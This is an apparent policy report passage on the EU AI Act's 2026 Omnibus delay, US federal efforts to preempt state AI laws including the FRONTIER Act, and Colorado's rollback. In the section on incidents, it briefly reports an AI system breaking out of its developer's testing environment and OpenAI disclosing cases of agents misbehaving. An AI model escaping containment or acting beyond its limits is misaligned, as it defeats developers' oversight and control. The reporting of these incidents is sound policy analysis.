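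A product loses the exemption if it is significantly redesigned, and a company that wants to keep up with better AI models will probably have to do this at some point. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are redesigned. But some products that reach the market during the extra 16 months will stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as they are sold, so companies now have a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid large changes afterwards.

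### The failed talks of April and the deal of May

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators met on 28 April and gave up after 12 hours, although they already agreed on the delay. Conventus Law says the dispute was about how the AI Act fits with the EU's existing product-safety laws.

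Parliament, with German support, wanted to regulate AI inside some or all Annex I products mainly through the laws for those products, so that manufacturers would not have to satisfy two sets of rules. The Council and the Commission refused, according to Casovan in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, saw the case for removing overlaps but warned that this approach could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European work on AI standards, hoped that legislators would leave the structure of the high-risk rules alone, because changing it would remove some of the foundations of several years' work. Such a change could have further delayed the standards, which were already late.

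If the talks had failed for good, the high-risk duties would have taken effect on 2 August without the standards. Even some critics of the technology industry did not want that. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, complained that Big Tech was "probably popping champagne" while European companies that had prepared faced chaos (Foo, 2026, *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*).

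The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. They exempted only machinery from the direct application of the AI Act. For other products, such as toys and lifts, the Commission can later set aside particular AI Act requirements where the law covering that product protects people at least as well.

The two responsible committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament backed it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July.

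Members on both sides of the debate over regulation supported the deal in the June vote. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that the centre-right European People's Party voted almost unanimously in favour, along with 114 of 129 Socialists and 35 of 46 Greens. The Left cast 31 of the 57 votes against, and most members of the groups furthest to the right abstained. A Green who disliked the delay could still support the deal because it avoided a disorderly start in August and banned AI tools for making sexual deepfakes.

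Only 7 of the 73 French members who took part voted in favour. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, sees growing political divisions behind the comfortable majority, especially among French members. The totals do not show whether those who abstained wanted deeper or shallower cuts.

### What else became looser or stricter

Parliament and the Council reversed or softened some of the Commission's other cuts and added one of their own.

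| Rule | Original AI Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff understanding of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it, with no guaranteed level |
| Registering systems that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Required | Dropped | Required, with less information |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | No exemption | Machinery law applies, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
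| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| AI tools for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

Registration matters because a company can decide for itself that its system is not high-risk, even if the system is used in a sensitive area. For example, a hiring tool that only does a narrow preparatory task can count as not high-risk. The public database is one of the few ways outsiders can learn of this decision. The EU's data protection authorities, a European doctors' association and many civil society groups opposed dropping the duty to register, and the final law largely keeps it. But the law removes two items from the entry, including the short summary of why the provider thinks its system is not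 high-risk. The provider still has to write down its full assessment, which the authorities can request but the public can't.

The effect of the machinery exemption depends on the Commission, which must add requirements to the machinery law that give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's. These must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets that deadline, manufacturers will have one set of rules instead of two and the public will lose little protection. If it misses the deadline, AI safety functions in machines will lack the specific rules that the AI Act would have imposed.

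Legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Companies just above the size limit for small and medium-sized businesses, with fewer than 750 employees, get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. For most breaches, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For these companies the lower figure now applies, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €100 million falls from €15 million to €3 million.

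The Commission's AI Office, by contrast, gained power. It already supervised general-purpose models, and now also has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. For example, if the maker of a general-purpose model sells a recruitment tool based on it, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, will supervise the tool. Its officials can enter premises, copy records and impose fines, including daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

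These powers will have little effect without staff. The European Commission estimated in its proposal that the new tasks would need 53 full-time posts and that it could fill 15 of them with existing staff. The final law provides for "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations.

The same legislators tightened the act quickly when they banned sexual deepfakes. According to The Next Web (2026), the ban followed a controversy in late 2025 over the ability of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to undress people in images. It was in force about a year later. It covers tools made to produce such images, and general tools that can foreseeably be used to produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. People had seen who was being harmed and how, which is seldom true of the harms that the high-risk rules are meant to prevent.

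### Why the duties on the most capable models survived

The AI Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models almost untouched, including the extra ones for models with systemic risk. Those duties already applied, but under the original timetable the Commission could impose fines for breaking them only from 2 August 2026. Legislators could have postponed that date in the same bill, as the companies implied they should in their letter of July 2025, but did not.

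This is further evidence against the failed-forecast explanation, but it does not show that legislators kept the rules because they feared a catastrophe. They may have had little reason to change them. The duties on general-purpose models fall on few companies, most of them American, so relaxing them would have helped European business less than postponing the high-risk rules. Providers of these models also had a code of practice to follow, which the makers of high-risk systems lacked.

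The postponed Annex III duties address some potentially catastrophic harms as well as everyday ones, because they cover AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, where a failure could hurt many people at once. The rules on general-purpose models also lost one provision, which let the Commission approve the code of practice through a formal act that made it valid across the EU. Recital 41 plays down this change on the ground that such codes have limited legal effect.

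### Whether late standards were the real reason

The official reason for the delay was that standards and authorities were not ready in time, which was a real problem. In some countries, a company that had to comply in August 2026 would have had no authority to ask what the act required. The European Commission told member states in its slides, *Digital Omnibus* (2025), that the new timeline should solve the legal uncertainty caused by late standards and the poor preparation caused by late authorities. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, called the extension reasonable. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of fixing these problems, though they opposed several other changes.

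The lateness of the standards also explains the pattern of the delay better than either of the report's two main explanations does on its own. The EU postponed the duties that lacked standards but kept the original dates for those that had a code of practice. The late standards explain why so many Greens and Socialists voted for the law.

The missed technical deadline does not explain the rest of the law, such as the softer training duty or the lower fines for mid-sized companies. The companies' letter and Draghi's call for a pause show that the demand for a delay did not depend on the missed deadline. Arba Kokalari, Parliament's other lead negotiator, said on the day of the deal that Europe needed to promote innovation and make it easier to build AI, according to Parliament's announcement.

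The EU was also partly responsible for the lateness. Member states had to appoint the authorities, and the Commission had to write the guidance and could have adopted common specifications to fill some of the gaps. Nobody has shown that officials were slow on purpose, but a government that found the act too strict had little reason to hurry.

Both causes probably mattered, in different ways. The competitiveness programme gave the Commission a reason to reopen the act and a bill in which to do it. Late standards then made one change, the delay, acceptable to people who did not share the programme's aims. In the two-government game, late standards raised the compliance cost c, and politicians who already worried about losing investment were less willing to accept the increase. If the standards had arrived on time, the Commission would probably still have proposed some simplification, but a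 16-month delay would have been much harder to pass.

### Pressure from the United States

American officials also wanted the EU to relax its digital rules. Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In August the EU and the United States promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. On 24 November Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

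Most of this pressure came before the Commission's proposal and could have influenced it, though Lutnick's offer came five days after the proposal. However, the threats were aimed mainly at digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms, and the AI Act was rarely the main complaint. The Commission would be unlikely to admit giving in to a tariff threat, so the lack of an admission in its documents does not show that the threats had no effect.

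The law's changes are better evidence of whether Washington dictated it. If it had, the largest American AI companies should have gained the most. They benefited from the delay, because they sell high-risk systems too, and their trade association got the fixed dates it asked for. But they kept their duties as makers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office gained power over products they build on those models. The Commission's slides gave ChatGPT as an example. CCIA wanted a twelve-month grace period for marking AI-generated content, but the Commission proposed six months and legislators cut that to four. The new ban came after a scandal about an American chatbot. Parliament and Germany wanted the exemption that nearly made the talks fail, and it mainly concerned manufacturers.

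American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen its digital laws, but it explains the contents of the AI Omnibus less well than either concern about European competitiveness or the delay in standards.

### The missing impact assessment

The Commission normally publishes an impact assessment, which compares the effects of several options, before it proposes an important law. It did not publish one for the AI Omnibus, arguing that the changes were "technical in nature", that they only helped to carry out rules politicians had already agreed on, and that there were no options worth comparing. Instead it published a staff paper with its reasoning, the views it had collected and an estimate that the changes would save roughly €300 million to €430 million.

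Niestadt notes that not all stakeholders accepted this, and compares the Commission's argument with its guidelines, which require an assessment whenever it can choose between alternatives. An agreement between the EU institutions also generally requires an assessment for major initiatives. In September 2025, two months before the proposal, Parliament urged the Commission to prepare one for every legislative proposal.

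In the negotiations, Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates over moving ones, kept a registration duty that the Commission wanted to drop, and agreed on a third version of the duty on staff training. These choices undermine the claim that there were no options. The choice of date is also more than a technical matter, because it decides which products permanently escape the high-risk duties.

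The Commission's better argument for skipping a full assessment was that it would take time, and the August deadline was less than nine months after the proposal. That might justify a quick bill to change the dates, but not the permanent changes added to the same bill, which the deadline did not require. Without the assessment, legislators voted with no official comparison of how much each option would save companies and how much protection the public would lose.

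### Whether the EU gutted the act or only bought time

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, called the omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". BEUC, the European consumer organisation, thought it went far beyond targeted changes. Joshua Franco of Amnesty International warned that people would have even less protection from harmful AI systems. These critics were responding to the Commission's proposal, and some were also responding to changes to privacy law in the same package. Parliament and the Council later restored much of what the critics had defended, including registration and a training duty for companies.

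Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues from the opposite side that the AI Act overregulates, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and have only given Brussels more time. Lawyers at White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, agree that the extension does not materially reduce the work that companies will have to do. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that many companies were also disappointed with the wider simplification drive, and told the news outlet Politico that it was too slow, too costly and too complicated.

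Raposo's description fits the final text better than "gutted" does. The text keeps nearly all the requirements for high-risk systems, so a company that launches a recruitment program in 2028 will have to do almost everything the 2024 act required. But "bought time" understates the effect on the people these systems assess. The duties start in December 2027, so they will not help an applicant whom a biased program rejects earlier that year. They may not help an applicant rejected in 2029 either, if the employer is still using an exempt program. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but they do not require the maker to test and document the program in the same way.

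### What could change before the new dates

When the AI Omnibus entered into force, Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the rest of the digital package, which would change the GDPR and other laws on data and cybersecurity, according to White & Case. They had separated the AI part and dealt with it first because of the August deadline.

The Commission can narrow the AI Act further without a new law. By 2 August 2027 it has to specify which requirements it will limit for products covered by other safety laws that offer equivalent protection. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection, and Parliament or the Council can block the decision within three months. How much the Commission narrows the Act will depend largely on how strictly it judges equivalence.

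The Commission is also carrying out a "digital fitness check", a review of how the EU's digital laws work together and what their combined cost is to companies. The public consultation ended on 11 March 2026, and the Commission plans to publish the result in the first quarter of 2027. The AI Omnibus took just over eight months to go from proposal to law. At that speed, a bill that the Commission proposed in March 2027 could postpone the high-risk duties again shortly before they start on 2 December. Its supporters could repeat the 2026 argument that the standards are missing, but they would need another reason if the standards were ready by then.

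## How the US federal government tried to override state AI laws

Congress had left most AI rules to the states, so the US federal government had no law comparable to the EU's AI Act that it could weaken by amendment. Federal officials who wanted lighter rules therefore had to stop the states from applying theirs. They tried at least seven times between May 2025 and the end of 2026.

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law prevail over state law. Federal law includes the Constitution, treaties, statutes that Congress passes, and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing a clause that bars it. Courts can also find implied preemption when nobody could obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Both kinds of preemption require a federal law, and there was very little federal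 law on AI safety.

### A moratorium in a budget bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban relied on Congress's power over commerce between states and would not have replaced the state rules with federal ones. Senate leaders planned to pass the bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need, but Senate rules don't allow bills passed this way to include provisions without a real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a funding condition, which would have required states to suspend their AI laws to get a share of new federal money for broadband and AI.

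Senators voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strike the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, which cites the Washington Post. The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz had negotiated a shorter ban with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who then withdrew her support. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, Cruz voted to strike it too. The vote shows that a ban without accompanying federal rules couldn't win a majority, but not that 99 senators liked state AI laws.

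### The defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so it is a convenient place to attach provisions that might fail on their own. In late 2025, Republicans tried to add President Trump's requested block on state AI laws to the bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported that they gave up in December. Some Republicans had wanted to let states keep laws that protect children or prevent fraud, and later bills included such exceptions. Trump showed no sign of softening his opposition to laws like New York's RAISE Act.

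### What an executive order can do

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California as the hardest hit, because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

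The order did not and could not cancel any state law. An executive order is the president's instruction to federal officials. It can displace state law only if it rests on a power that Congress has given the president, and Congress has given the president no general power over state AI rules. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote four days after the order that the president lacked the authority to "eliminate" state laws. Butler is a committed opponent of preemption, but the order's design fits his view, since it told officials to challenge the laws in court instead of declaring them void.

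Lawsuits can achieve more, because the Justice Department can ask a federal court to strike down a state law that violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. It might argue that a law places too heavy a burden on commerce between states, but that is hard to prove. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's rules on how farmers keep pigs, although the rules mostly affected farms in other states. Free speech may be a more promising argument against laws like SB 53, which mainly require companies to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate content.

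The federal government may also get some of what it wants without winning a case. A state has to pay to defend its law, companies don't know whether to prepare for it, and legislators may decide that a milder version is easier to defend. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

The funding condition puts pressure on a state by withholding federal money if it keeps its law. Congress often attaches conditions to money for states, and courts generally allow this if the conditions are clear, relate to the purpose of the money and leave states a real choice. A president who adds a condition that Congress did not write has a weaker legal case, but a state may not want to spend years finding out whether the condition is legal. In the two-government game, a state that keeps its law and loses federal money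 f gets b − c − f instead of b − c. With b = 5, c = 2 and m = 2, keeping the law was better by 1, so losing slightly more than 1 would change the state's decision.

The BEAD condition covered only the programme's "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its networks, so a state that defied the order would still get its broadband connections. But the order could put much more money at risk, because it also required all federal agencies to assess whether they could make discretionary grants conditional on states not passing, or not enforcing, AI laws that conflicted with its policy.

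### Recommendations from the White House and an opinion from the FTC

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework had no legal force. The White House sought a law from Congress because the order could not override state laws on its own.

Blackburn proposed her own draft the same month. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes it as broader than a simple preemption measure. Blackburn wanted "one federal rulebook for AI", but the draft would also have placed a duty of care on AI developers, required platforms to protect minors, and ended Section 230, the law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Technology companies would therefore have escaped state AI laws only by accepting substantial new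 federal duties and greater liability.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, tried implied preemption. On 1 July it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

Executive Order 14365 had asked the FTC for such a statement. Its argument is that federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, while a state law against discrimination may lead a developer to change a model's answers. If the original answers were accurate, the changed ones deceive people, so the developer cannot obey both laws. This last step is doubtful. If an employer's software stops using applicants' addresses to reject them, its output changes, but the new output contains no false statement.

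Even a final policy statement would only explain how the FTC interprets the law, and judges could disagree. EPIC told the FTC in July that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. The FTC's example was already out of date, because Colorado's governor had signed the replacement law seven weeks before the vote. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

### The Great American AI Act

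In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They sought to displace state law through an act of Congress, the one method that could certainly do so. The draft came a few weeks after Illinois legislators passed a bill on the most capable AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

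The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but let them regulate how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would also have imposed federal duties on developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies these as the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

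Opponents objected to the draft bill for different reasons. The conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft also covered education, fraud, data centres and whistleblowers, which gave people more to object to.

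The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the June draft. They kept the parts about the Commerce Department and narrowed the preemption clause, according to Capitol Releases, which covers announcements by members of Congress. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill.

### Thresholds and duties in the FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill sorts developers into three tiers.

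| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the past three years | Publish and follow a risk framework; pay for an independent audit every year; register with the government |
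| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the past three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table. Because the tiers count spending as well as revenue, they include a well-funded company with almost no sales. SB 53 would exempt such a company from its framework duty, which applies only above $500 million in annual revenue.

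An auditor checks each year whether a company follows the framework it wrote for itself, while a verifier assesses whether that framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. They are good enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. For example, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits would pass if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, because the expected damage would be $10 billion. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected damage would be $100 billion and the model would fail. The bill doesn't set a maximum risk, so a company that expects enormous benefits could justify a very dangerous model.

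The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and orders could be renewed if the secretary made a new finding each time. Anyone who deliberately violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds by any other means.

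As written, these duties are stricter than those in California's SB 53, which gives companies 15 days to report most incidents and requires no independent audit. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, while the FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so an audit 30 days late could bring a fine of up to $30 million. Replacing SB 53 with this bill would therefore not, by itself, lower the standard for the largest companies.

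The protection could still decline over time. A new under secretary of commerce would write the minimum requirements for frameworks and license the verifiers, so the protection would depend heavily on who held the post. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but only Congress could lower them if dangerous models came to need less computing power.

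State attorneys general could sue to enforce the main duties, which would offer some protection if the federal government didn't act. But if the Justice Department sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop. A federal administration that preferred a lenient settlement could therefore sue to stop a state's case and then settle on its own terms.

### What the preemption clause covers

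Section 9 of the bill bars any state or local government from adopting or enforcing a law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them
- audits and verification by outsiders
- the reporting of safety incidents

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind the sponsors meant the clause to target. States would keep their general laws, rules for organisations that use AI, laws that protect minors, and rules for their own purchases of AI. For example, a state could still penalise an employer for using a biased hiring tool.

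Accounts differ on how long the ban would last. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, criticised a three-year provision at a conference on 1 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The June draft had a three-year limit. The July bill's clause is narrower but has no end date, so states would get their powers back only if Congress changed the law again.

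The clause is also less precise about small developers than the sponsors' summary implies. It protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. Most state rules for smaller models should fall outside the ban, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. But the section on incident reports refers to safety or security incidents involving "an AI model", whether or not they pose a catastrophic risk. A court could read it as blocking a state from making a small company report a dangerous failure, even though the company would have no federal duty to report it.

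It is also unclear what "new" means. If it means obligations that a state creates after the federal act, California could argue that it can keep enforcing SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The sponsors evidently intended otherwise, since their summary names SB 53, but judges give more weight to the words of a statute than to a summary of it.

The bill's timing would also leave a gap between state and federal rules. The ban on state rules has no separate starting date, so it would apply from enactment, but large developers would have at least a year before they had to publish a federal framework. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its own framework requirement that day, and the federal one would not start until 1 March 2028. The Commerce Department would have until late August 2027 to set up a system for receiving incident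 reports. For part of that year, large developers might have fewer binding safety duties than they have now.

Supporters of stricter rules had other complaints. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption clause and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the public could send incident reports to the under secretary, but the bill would not protect employees from being fired for doing so. California's SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, and that part of the law would probably survive because whistleblower protection falls outside the three areas that the ban covers.

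The bill's sponsors wanted uniform rules and treated the danger as real. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) promises both protection from catastrophic risk and an end to the "patchwork" of state regulations. The bill would override state laws on the most capable models and spare those on hiring. That choice alone would fit the failed-forecast explanation, but legislators who believed that the danger had not arrived would hardly have replaced the overridden laws with outside verifiers and emergency shutdown orders.

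### From a ceiling to a floor

The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action by early September. On 19 November, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan published a new summary that, according to Broadband Breakfast, calls for "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand.

For example, a company that earned $600 million and spent $3 billion on AI over the past three years would be a large frontier developer but not a very large one, so the federal bill would require one audit a year. Three states have different audit rules.

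| State rule | Audits under the July ceiling | Audits under a floor |
|---|---|---|
| One every six months | One a year | Two a year |
| One every two years | One a year | One a year |
| None | One a year | One a year |

Under the ceiling, the first state's stricter rule has no effect. The state's attorney general could sue the company for missing the federal audit but could not demand a second audit. Under the floor, the company has to arrange two audits a year to do business there, and one of them could presumably also satisfy the federal requirement.

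A harder case is a state law that requires an audit every six months but lets a company hire an auditor in which it owns shares, which the federal bill forbids. If judges compared the two laws as a whole, they would have to decide whether more frequent audits matter more than independent ones. If they compared them provision by provision, the company would need two independent audits a year, a combination that neither legislature wrote. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by naming an official to decide or listing the state laws that survive.

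A federal floor would stop states from attracting developers with safety rules weaker than the federal ones, but a state with stricter rules would still risk losing companies. Companies would also still face most of the patchwork of differing state laws. Matt Schruers, the head of the trade group CCIA, said at the December conference that the real question was whether there was a "harmonized national approach". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes Schruers as leading the industry side of a fight that companies had already lost in the Senate and in Connecticut.

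Some of Schruers's examples support a national law in general more than they support the FRONTIER Act's ceiling. One example was that some state laws require services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. Even the July bill would not resolve that conflict, because it lets states keep their laws on minors. Schruers also worried about the cost to smaller businesses, but the state laws that the bill targets apply mainly to companies that train enormous models, so overriding them would save a small business very little.

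Butler proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. The July bill divides responsibility in a similar way, but it would block much of Fiefia's own proposal in Utah, which would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

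### How incidents changed the bills

Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, said in the July announcement that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". Trahan said Congress had to act before the next major incident.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm. CFO Dive reports that Lieu's statement on the bill followed a disclosure by OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act would give only the Commerce Department the power to stop a model in an emergency, so Congress could not pass both bills unchanged.

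The July breakout cannot explain the bill's main duties or its narrower preemption clause, because it happened in the week of the announcement. The sponsors had published most of their plan in June and spent the next seven weeks revising it. The breakout did give them a vivid argument for a bill they had already written. Later incidents are more likely to have caused the November revision. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. But Democrats won control of both houses between those reports and Trahan's proposal, so the incidents may have mattered less than the new majority.

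The White House also became more willing to ask companies for safety measures. On 29 September AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. On 3 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

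The Accord is not a law, so it does not override any state law. A company that leaves it owes no fine, although the FTC might treat a broken public promise as deception, as it has in privacy cases. The timetable is odd because the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Schruers had a similar concern about compulsory audits, and said lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure. If the companies manage to work with outside auditors, they will find it harder to argue that a law requiring audits is impractical. But officials could also use the Accord to argue that states no longer need their own laws.

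Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of H.R. 9925 will have to reintroduce it after 3 January 2027. Democratic majorities in the new Congress should make a floor easier to pass, but it will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Trump has opposed strict state laws since 2025, and a floor would preserve them. Republican supporters may also lose interest in a bill that no longer gives companies a single national rule. A return to a ceiling would require many Democrats to vote to cancel laws that their own states had passed.

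### How much state law the federal government had displaced by December 2026

By early December 2026, the federal government had not legally displaced any state AI safety law. Congress had passed no preemption statute, and Broadband Breakfast's overview of 29 November still treated a court ruling for the Justice Department or the FTC as an open question. States had meanwhile continued to legislate. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that they were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to. Even CCIA, which wants a single national standard, described state regulation as expanding in a report announced on 1 December (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

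Federal pressure probably had more effect than this count implies. Colorado weakened its law while the Justice Department was suing over it. Fiefia withdrew the Utah bill after the White House called it unfixable, and plans to bring it back next session. Neither case proves that federal pressure was decisive, since Colorado's legislators had already delayed their law in 2025 and many state bills fail without such pressure. But in both, federal threats may have contributed. Although the administration could not cancel state laws, it made them harder to keep or pass, which gave states with doubts about their own laws a reason to back down before a court ruled.

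## Which state and national laws were cut and which survived

Colorado's AI Act is the clearest American case of a rollback because the state passed the law in full, then removed its main duties before they took effect. Other governments heard similar complaints from companies, and some faced the same threats from Washington, but they kept their laws or changed them less.

### Colorado's two years of second thoughts

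When Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, he told legislators in a letter that it could harm an industry important to the state and that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. About four weeks later Polis, Senator Robert Rodriguez, who wrote the act, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would enforce it, promised in a joint letter to revise it. They feared that it would lead to job losses and make it harder for companies to raise money. The three had told companies more than a year and a half before the act was due to start that its contents were not final, so companies had little reason to spend money preparing for it.

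Agreeing on the changes was harder. Rodriguez dropped an attempted fix in spring 2025 because few of the people involved supported it. During a special session of the legislature in August, a deal seemed close on a Sunday night but had collapsed by Monday morning, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The main dispute was over joint and several liability, under which a victim of discrimination could recover full damages from either the developer of a system or the organisation using it, regardless of which was more at fault. Kiowa County Press quotes Rodriguez complaining that the technology industry had decided overnight that it would rather return to the 2024 law than accept the compromise. Companies had spent a year attacking that law, so they presumably rejected the compromise because they expected a better offer, which they later received.

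Legislators could then agree only to delay the law's effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis was concerned that the law would impose high costs on businesses and on state and local governments, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

In October 2025 Polis brought business, education, union and civil rights groups together in private. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reported in March that they had unanimously agreed on a replacement. The replacement, SB 189, passed the legislature in less than two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed the law on 14 May, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

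### What the replacement took out

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk-management programme and assess a system's impact | Yes | No |
| Report discrimination risks to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Give organisations that use a system technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Tell people when AI plays a significant part in a decision about them | Yes | Yes |
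| Let people correct wrong data | Yes | Yes |
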